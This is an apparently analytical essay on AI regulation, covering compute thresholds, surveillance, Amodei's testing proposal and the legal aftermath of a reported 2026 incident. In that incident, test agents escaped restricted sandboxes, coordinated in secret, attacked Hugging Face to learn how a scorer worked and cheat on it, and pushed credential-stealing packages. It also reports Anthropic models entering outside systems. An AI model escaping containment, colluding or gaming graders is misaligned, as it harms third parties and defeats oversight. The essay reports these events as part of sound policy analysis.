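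1. **Pictures processed.** Training took 180,000 steps with 512 pictures in each, or about 92 million pictures. That is 16 passes through the dataset.
2. **Operations per picture.** The network needs about 24 billion operations to turn one small picture into a vector. Learning from the picture takes about three times as many, or 73 billion, because the software also has to work out how to adjust the network.

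Multiplying them gives

92 million × 73 billion ≈ 6.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations is about 1.5 million times higher than the computation used to train the model, and California's is 15 million times higher. A single data-centre chip that performs 300 trillion operations a second could train the model in about six hours, but would need more than a thousand years to reach the EU's threshold.

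Larger training runs for face recognition also fall far short of the EU threshold. Training the same network for 20 passes on the 42 million pictures in WebFace42M would take about 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. A developer would need roughly a thousand photographs of every person alive to reach the threshold in 16 passes.

If lawmakers lowered the threshold to 10¹⁸ FLOP, the rule would apply to anyone who rents one chip for an hour, including students and hospital researchers. Andreessen's objection about monitoring every computer would then be a good one.

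Both training thresholds also exclude the computation used to run a model. Turning Clearview's 60 billion pictures into vectors with this network would take about 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, more than 200 times as much as training it.

### Models that read bulk records

Some surveillance does depend on models large enough to cross the thresholds. An agency that wants to link anonymous posts to real names, or summarise thousands of emails, would probably use a general-purpose language model. A common rule of thumb puts the training computation of such a model at six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and each token (a word or part of a word) in the training text. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens:

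6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

That is above the EU's threshold and below California's. The leading models of 2026 probably exceed both.

But an agency may not need the largest model. Llama 3.1 also comes in a version with 70 billion parameters, which took about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, below both thresholds. Meta lets anyone download either version. If an agency had 10,000 tokens of text (about 7,500 words) on each of a million people, the smaller model would need about 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP to process it all. That could be done on 54 chips in a day and, at $3 an hour for each chip, would cost about $4,000.

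Compute thresholds can also become outdated. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* and related commentary, LawAI, a legal research institute, expects that more efficient training will soon produce models that fall below 10²⁶ FLOP but are more capable than today's best. Lawmakers can raise or redefine the threshold so that the rule still covers the most powerful models, but this would do little to limit surveillance, because a model two years behind the frontier may already be good enough to sort people's messages.

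Even a developer above the threshold has few duties related to surveillance. SB 53 requires it to assess whether its model could contribute to 50 deaths, but does not require it to assess whether the model can compile a dossier on a journalist.

### Amodei's division of the problem

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks rules on frontier models should deal with other dangers and leave surveillance to privacy law. He supported SB 53 but had mixed feelings about SB 1047, because rules written too early can require a lot of work on minor risks and miss the major ones. By June 2026 he thought the dangers were clear enough for binding rules, as he explained in *Policy on the AI Exponential*.

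Amodei proposed that qualified outsiders test every model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model if the tests showed an unacceptable risk, much as aviation authorities can ground an unsafe aircraft. He would limit this power to the four risks and add protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

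Amodei's essay treats surveillance as a civil liberties issue. He warns that AI could study widely available information on a huge scale and infer the most private details of every citizen's life. His main remedy is to close the data-broker gap, which lets agencies buy records without a judge's approval. He doesn't propose testing models for their surveillance abilities.

There are good reasons to treat the two problems differently. A tester can ask a model for help with a dangerous virus and judge the answer without knowing who else might ask. But testing how well a model summarises emails doesn't show how much harm it could do, because the harm depends on who uses the skill and why. Narayanan and Kapoor described the same problem with phishing. Most customers are also paying for the ability to summarise text such as emails.

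The government is also a poor judge of surveillance risk, because it is one of the main buyers of surveillance tools. The Pentagon cut off Anthropic after the company refused to drop its ban on mass surveillance of Americans. Officials who wanted that ban removed would be unlikely to block a model for being too good at surveillance.

### Objections from both sides

Opponents of rules on development can argue that the rules serve Anthropic's interests. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that critics would accuse the company of trying to lock in its dominance or of using frightening scenarios as marketing. Mandatory tests would take a smaller share of a large company's revenue than of a new competitor's. But a high compute threshold would exempt most start-ups, so the burden would fall on competitors that can already afford enormous training runs.

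A more serious worry is that officials could abuse the power to block models. The government labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk and, within four months, used export law to force it to withdraw two models. Amodei says a new law must guard against favouritism, but gives no details. Supporters can reply that companies are already exposed to this kind of power, and that a statute with listed risks and outside tests would restrain officials more than the current arrangement. This reply is convincing if courts can review the decisions quickly, because a company that wins its case after a year may already have lost its customers.

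The fixed list of four risks is also in tension with Amodei's own warning about rigid rules. The list protects developers from arbitrary decisions, but it leaves some risks out. If a fifth danger appeared, the government could not block a model because of it until Congress amended the law.

People who want stricter limits on surveillance can object that the remedy is much narrower than the danger Amodei describes. Closing the data-broker gap would stop agencies from buying records, but they could still analyse camera footage, driving-licence photographs or intercepted messages that they already hold, or anything on a public web page. Lermen and colleagues' agent unmasked forum users without buying their data. An agency could therefore continue to study "widely available" information much as before, unless Congress also limited what it may search for and keep.

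Congress might also pass only half of the plan. It has not yet closed the data-broker gap, and Barmann (2026) notes in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* that a broader AI bill is still pending despite support from OpenAI and Anthropic.

Amodei's plan could be modestly expanded to measure models' surveillance abilities without blocking models because of them. Lermen and colleagues' experiment could serve as a standard test, and at their prices, testing a model on all 338 people would cost at most about $1,350. Developers could publish the share of people their model identified. This would give legislators an early warning about how cheap it has become to identify anonymous people, while Congress and the courts would still decide what agencies may do with the model.

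### The break-in at Hugging Face

A power to block a model's release cannot prevent harm the model does during testing. Such harm occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test and restricted their internet access, according to *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026). AI agents running on the models got past the restrictions and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data.

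Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research investigated the attack on Hugging Face in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had worked out how to communicate. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete because of mistakes in the test. They looked for ways to cheat, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Agents joined even though they recognised that the attack went beyond their tasks.

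Wijk and colleagues had only six days at OpenAI's offices and relied on "often-unreliable AI agents" to analyse most of the records. OpenAI chose what to give them and could remove confidential details, but they wrote that it removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. Their account is good evidence of what the agents did from July 7 to July 13. It doesn't settle whether OpenAI missed earlier warnings, because they did not examine incidents from training or the company's own investigation.

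Anthropic also lost control of some of its tests. Days after OpenAI's disclosure, it reported that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during evaluations, because a mistake had left some test environments connected to the internet. Two of the three organisations had not noticed, according to Cohen and colleagues.

These incidents contradict the first premise of the case for regulating only use, which is that AI systems harm people when they are used, not while they are being built. The exception applies only to systems that can act on other computers, which a face-matching model in training can't do. An agent can obtain private records while it is still being trained. California alleges that OpenAI's agents also attacked foreign government databases containing sensitive health information.

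SB 53 was badly suited to the break-in. LawAI points out that the law requires a developer to report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. It is also not publicly known whether the internal model mainly responsible had crossed the law's training threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. LawAI recommends that frontier developers report any autonomous cyberattack by one of their models, even if it causes no harm and regardless of how much computation was used to train the model. Applying the duty to the company would resemble the entity-based regulation that Ball and Ramakrishnan favour. California's governor has ordered state agencies to recommend changes to the law.

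Reporting helps others prepare but doesn't contain an agent. To contain agents, lawmakers would need to regulate how companies run dangerous tests, for example by requiring isolation, continuous monitoring and a reliable way to stop the agents. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that OpenAI has since tightened its test environment, and that the company says this will slow its research while it fixes the flaws. The article also describes the AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan bill that Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on July 23. The bill would require large developers to have technical means of throttling their models, a requirement similar to the shutdown duty in SB 1047.

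### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two existing laws, neither written for AI. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practices. The law of public nuisance lets officials act against someone who endangers a community. California courts applied it to companies that had promoted lead paint for use in homes, and in 2019 three of those companies agreed to pay $305 million.

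Neither law requires the state to prove that anyone at OpenAI wanted to attack Hugging Face. California Attorney General Bonta argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because the company tested models it knew were dangerous, using a flawed environment and without proper oversight. He also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has yet tested these claims. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

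Fines may be the least important part of the case. The Unfair Competition Law allows up to $2,500 per violation, so counting 80 losses of control as 80 violations would bring at most $200,000. The total could be far higher if the court counted every customer whom OpenAI misled. Bonta also wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from them. An order about how the company tests unreleased models would restrict development, even though it came from a court applying old laws.

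Such an order would bind only OpenAI. Anthropic and other developers could keep their own methods until someone sued them, whereas a safety standard set by the legislature would bind all developers at once. Pusateri's complaint about being singled out is therefore a better argument for a general rule than for leaving developers alone.

### Hacking law and an act nobody intended

Mishcon de Reya, a British law firm, concluded from OpenAI's own account that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a hacking law, would probably apply if a person had done what the agents did. But the Act punishes intentional access, and nobody at OpenAI appears to have intended the agents to enter Hugging Face.

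Cohen and colleagues suggest a way around this. One part of the Act covers someone who intentionally enters a computer without authorisation and "recklessly causes damage". They argue that a company might be reckless if it switched off safeguards and gave a skilled hacking model even a restricted connection to the internet. But recklessness in that part of the Act applies only to the damage, so prosecutors must still prove that the access was intentional.

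They also cite the case of Robert Morris, who in 1988 released a program that copied itself across the early internet and disabled many computers. An appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991, ruling that prosecutors had to prove he intended the access, but didn't have to prove he intended the damage. The precedent would help prosecutors if OpenAI had sent its agents into other people's computers and the agents had then done more harm than it expected. But OpenAI can say it meant to keep them inside the test.

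The Act is easier to apply when a company sends an agent somewhere on purpose. In March 2026 a federal court barred Perplexity, an AI search company, from using its browser agent to help customers shop on Amazon, as Wu describes in a commentary for a Harvard law journal. Perplexity had designed the agent to visit such websites, so the court did not have to decide whether the agent had escaped.

The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI on September 29 under California's hacking law, which covers anyone who "knowingly" and without permission causes access to a computer. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the group also relies on a state law, in effect since January, that bars companies from arguing in their defense that their AI caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

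The January law removes an excuse, but it doesn't prove what OpenAI knew. The suit alleges that the company knew its agents were out of control, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. If employees saw the agents leave the test and let them continue, a court could more easily find that OpenAI knowingly caused the access. If they learned of the break-in only from Hugging Face, as OpenAI maintains, the claim is much weaker.

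Negligence is a better fit. A victim would have to show that the developer failed to take reasonable precautions against a foreseeable harm, which gets easier to argue with every incident, as Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* explains. But somebody has to sue. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, has praised OpenAI's cooperation, and his company has joined an OpenAI programme that gives cyber defenders access to its models. A victim that depends on good relations with the leading AI companies may prefer cooperation to a lawsuit.

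LawAI wants prosecutors to test the existing Act, and wants Congress to extend it to developers and deployers who recklessly cause unauthorised access through AI agents. A recklessness rule would close the gap without requiring a licence to train a model, but its effect would depend on how courts judged precautions. Cohen and colleagues already advise companies to document each decision to reduce safeguards, since a written risk analysis can be an effective defence. Courts would have to check that the analysis described real containment and that the company had taken other precautions.

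### The European inquiries and the research exemption

The EU AI Act may not apply to the tests. Some lawyers argue that the incidents fall under its exemption for research and testing before release. The Next Web reported that the European Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic by mid-October 2026 how they contain and test their models. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

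That argument is strongest for the internal model that did most of the damage. OpenAI says it never intended to release that model, so the Act may never have applied to it. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. The agents did reach real computers, but an escape hardly fits that definition.

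The argument is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part. OpenAI released it on July 9, after the tests had begun but before the agents entered Hugging Face. LawAI argues that this model's involvement means the Act applies to the incident, and that OpenAI's report to the Commission then had to cover every model that played a significant part. Some legal scholars go further and hold that the duties apply while a company is building a model it plans to release in the EU, although regulators can enforce them only after its release.

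Even if the Act applies, it isn't clear that OpenAI had a duty to report the break-in. The Act's definition of a "serious incident" includes serious harm to property, which seems to mean physical objects. The Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches, but the guidelines don't bind the courts. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident but not an earlier one in May, when its agents flooded a public software library with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials.

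OpenAI could also argue that the Commission can't punish it for what happened in July, because the Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose models began on August 2, 2026, about three weeks after the break-in. The Commission could answer that the duties themselves had applied since August 2025. It could also investigate how the companies have run their tests since August 2026, which would avoid the question of timing but not the dispute over the research exemption.
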